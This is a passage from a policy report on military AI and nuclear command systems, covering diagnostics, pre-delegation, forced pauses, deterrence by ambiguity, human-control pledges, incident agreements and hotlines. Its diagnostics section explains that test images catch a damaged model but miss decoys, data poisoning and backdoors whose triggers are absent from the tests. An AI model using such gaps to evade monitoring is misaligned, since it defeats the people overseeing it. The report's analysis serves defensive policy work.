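An officer needs to know whether a display has become unreliable, and a model's confidence percentages cannot show this. Kunertova recommends that NATO continuously run diagnostics and look for signs of deception. One simple method is to mix test images whose correct labels the engineers know into the model's input. If a model normally labels 95 out of 100 correctly, chance alone would produce a score of 80 or lower less than once in a million such tests.

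The test would reveal a damaged model, but not a decoy that fools an undamaged one, or a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test images. Engineers could add other checks, such as showing how old each piece of data is and how many independent sensors support it.

Warnings can also add to the risk, because some will be false. Suppose a force has 50 systems and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of wrongly reporting interference. At least one will do so on about 40 per cent of days, and in a crisis a nervous staff might take that as the first sign of an attack. It would be safer for the software to report only what it can measure, such as that an image is 40 minutes old, and let people judge who caused the delay. Kunertova thinks that complex AI systems will make interference hard to tell from ordinary failure, so any culprit named by a diagnostic would often be a guess.

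### Keeping nuclear and conventional systems apart

A government could give its nuclear forces their own warning satellites and links, so that an enemy could fight a conventional war without attacking them. But as the earlier calculation showed, an attack on a purely nuclear satellite would be more alarming than one on a shared satellite. The government would also have to pay for two sets of satellites, and an enemy could not easily verify which forces receive a satellite's data.

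The United States has been moving the other way. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its services listed integrating NC3 as one of five priorities. One argument for this is that a president with more routes for sending orders is harder to cut off. But progress may be slow. In 2025, Congress's auditors were still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the plan and measure results.

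Partial separation would be cheaper than full separation. Nuclear and conventional forces could share a satellite's raw data but process it on separate computers, so that corrupted targeting software could not alter a nuclear warning. This would not protect the satellite.

### Acting without orders, or waiting

Pre-delegation lets a force respond when it cannot reach its leaders or has no time to ask them. Most armed forces already use it for self-defence. A ship's captain, for example, can shoot down an incoming missile without first asking a minister. Kunertova urges NATO to go further by agreeing in advance what would trigger a response and who could order it. Speed is a particular problem for NATO because it relies on its members for some cyber operations, so it may have to wait for several governments during an attack that lasts minutes.

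Delegating authority to commanders weakens political control, as Iran's leaders found when some of their units kept firing. Governments can limit this danger by delegating acts that they can undo or that stay near their own territory, such as sending up aircraft, switching to backup links or shooting down drones, and reserving for themselves any decision to strike another country's territory. Even then, a commander who has lost contact may misjudge which kind of act the situation calls for.

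A forced pause has the opposite purpose. The rules might require an officer to wait ten minutes, or to find a second source, before firing at a target that only the software has identified. Suppose that waiting costs 10 if an attack is real, that firing by mistake costs 200, and that a pause reveals half of all mistakes. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, pausing is better when

(1 − p) × 0.5 × 200 > p × 10,

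which means whenever *p* is below 91 per cent. If waiting costs 100, because the enemy would destroy the force in those ten minutes, the limit falls to 50 per cent. Backups lower the cost of waiting, so an army that can absorb the first blow can also better afford to stop and think.

No government has publicly adopted a minimum waiting time for battlefield decisions, and an army that did so alone would give its enemy time to act during the wait. The nearest equivalent is the American policy, which Horowitz quotes, of keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy doesn't guarantee the person any time to think.

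### Deterrence by ambiguity

Kunertova also advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity". NATO would show that it can withstand attacks on its AI while keeping the workings of its most sensitive systems secret, so that an enemy could not estimate what it would gain or lose by attacking. It would warn that deliberate interference with decision-support software could have serious consequences, without saying what would trigger a response or what that response would be. NATO has not announced this as policy.

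Secrecy makes technical sense because it makes the models harder to fool. The threat is harder to justify, because a government that does not know where a threshold lies may cross it by accident. Rivals may also assume the worst about what they don't know, as they do in Kunertova's own scenario, in which exaggerated claims about AI mislead governments.

Kunertova wants the NATO allies to agree on the thresholds even if they do not publish them, and asks, for example, whether poisoning an adversary's data should count as an offensive cyber operation. Agreement would prevent confusion within NATO, but Moscow could still be unsure where the thresholds lie. It might be better to keep the models and the locations of the most important servers secret, but to advertise the backups and say clearly which attacks would look like preparation for nuclear war. An enemy would then know that an attack was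 unlikely to work and which targets to avoid, but not how to fool the software.

### Human control of military AI

Agreements between rivals can address fears that neither can remove alone. Their status in late 2026 varies a lot.

| Measure | Status | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statements on human control | Made in 2024 and 2026; no published rules | Very little |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Sixty countries; not binding | Published policies, but seldom practice |
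| Autonomous incidents agreement | Proposal | Whether the other side sends notices and attends meetings |
| Ban on attacking NC3 | Proposal | Destruction, but often not hacking |
| US-Chinese channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 | Whether anyone answers |

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it would not prevent a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning from software.

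Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise could forbid the automatic modes that air defences have used for decades, but a government could keep the second by having a person order the start of an operation and letting machines run the rest. By the end of the month, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

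The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. Its endorsers commit to testing their systems, training the people who use them and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Jamming can make the last commitment impossible to keep. Neither China nor Russia was among the early endorsers.

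Checking any such promise is difficult. Fujimoto and Benz compare the task to inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. An AI system has no equivalent physical signature, and its owner could change how much autonomy it has with a software update after the inspectors left.

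Horowitz adds that the governments least sure they could retaliate have the most reason to refuse to promise human control over nuclear launch. The countries that sign most readily may therefore be those least likely to automate their forces anyway.

### An agreement on accidents

Because outsiders cannot see how autonomous a weapon is, Horowitz suggests starting with notification instead of limits. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft and arranged to discuss incidents. Horowitz credits it with lowering the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Under an autonomous incidents agreement, countries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, so that a rival who encountered a malfunctioning drone would have some reason to believe its behavior was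 unintended.

Such trust would take years of peacetime notices to build, and a government could abuse it by calling an attack an accident. Kunertova anticipates this and advises NATO not to move its thresholds when an enemy claims to have lost control of a system. But if NATO always followed that advice, an enemy would gain nothing by sending it an honest notice. Governments may also withhold information because it could help a rival improve its own systems.

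The agreement is still a proposal, but the meetings it could build on are taking place. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The published summary does not mention AI.

### Leaving nuclear command alone

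Several specialists have proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to attack one another's NC3. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, suggested in 2014 that they agree not to hack these systems. In 2021 Acton and two colleagues proposed that China, Russia and the United States keep their spacecraft a minimum distance from one another's satellites in high orbits, where many warning satellites are. Each country could check compliance by tracking the others' satellites, which is much easier than judging their intentions, but the rule would not address hacking.

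A wider ban would also require states to give up useful military options. They would have to spare satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and an enemy could exploit this by moving more of its conventional work onto protected satellites. The United States would have to give up part of its plans for damage limitation in a nuclear war, which include disabling an enemy's nuclear command.

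New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other equipment that the other used to check compliance, but it expired in February 2026. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement, which China never joined, still obliges Washington and Moscow to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war.

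The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Vladimir Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's "peace declaration". None of the main commitments listed in Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) concerns attacks on warning or command systems.

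### Hotlines that nobody answers

A hotline lets a government explain an accident or ask about a satellite that has gone silent before either side decides how to respond. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose.

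Existing hotlines have often failed for political reasons. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room the few times the Americans had used it. When China refused a call after the United States shot down its balloon in 2023, the Chinese defence ministry said the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing was withholding contact in protest, even though contact matters most in a crisis.

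Analysts offer two further explanations. Chinese officials may fear that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to operate ships and aircraft closer to China by making such operations seem safer. And an officer who answers the hotline may lack the authority to say anything until the country's leaders have agreed on a position, which could take too long in a crisis.

Relations have improved since then. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes a call between the two defence chiefs that April as one of many renewed contacts. The two armed forces held the fourth meeting of their crisis communications group in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026). They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to *U.S., China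 Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026). But these meetings took place in a calm period, and China has cut off military contacts during a dispute before.

Routine use of a hotline would make silence on the line less likely and easier to interpret. Operators in Washington and Moscow have traditionally tested their hotline every hour, so each side soon learns of a technical fault. The United States and China could do the same and agree that the duty officer may always accept a message, even if only a leader may reply. They would also need to keep the line separate from the cables and satellites that their armed forces plan to attack. Otherwise, the first attacks of a war could disable the line and prevent either side from sending an explanation that might end the fighting.
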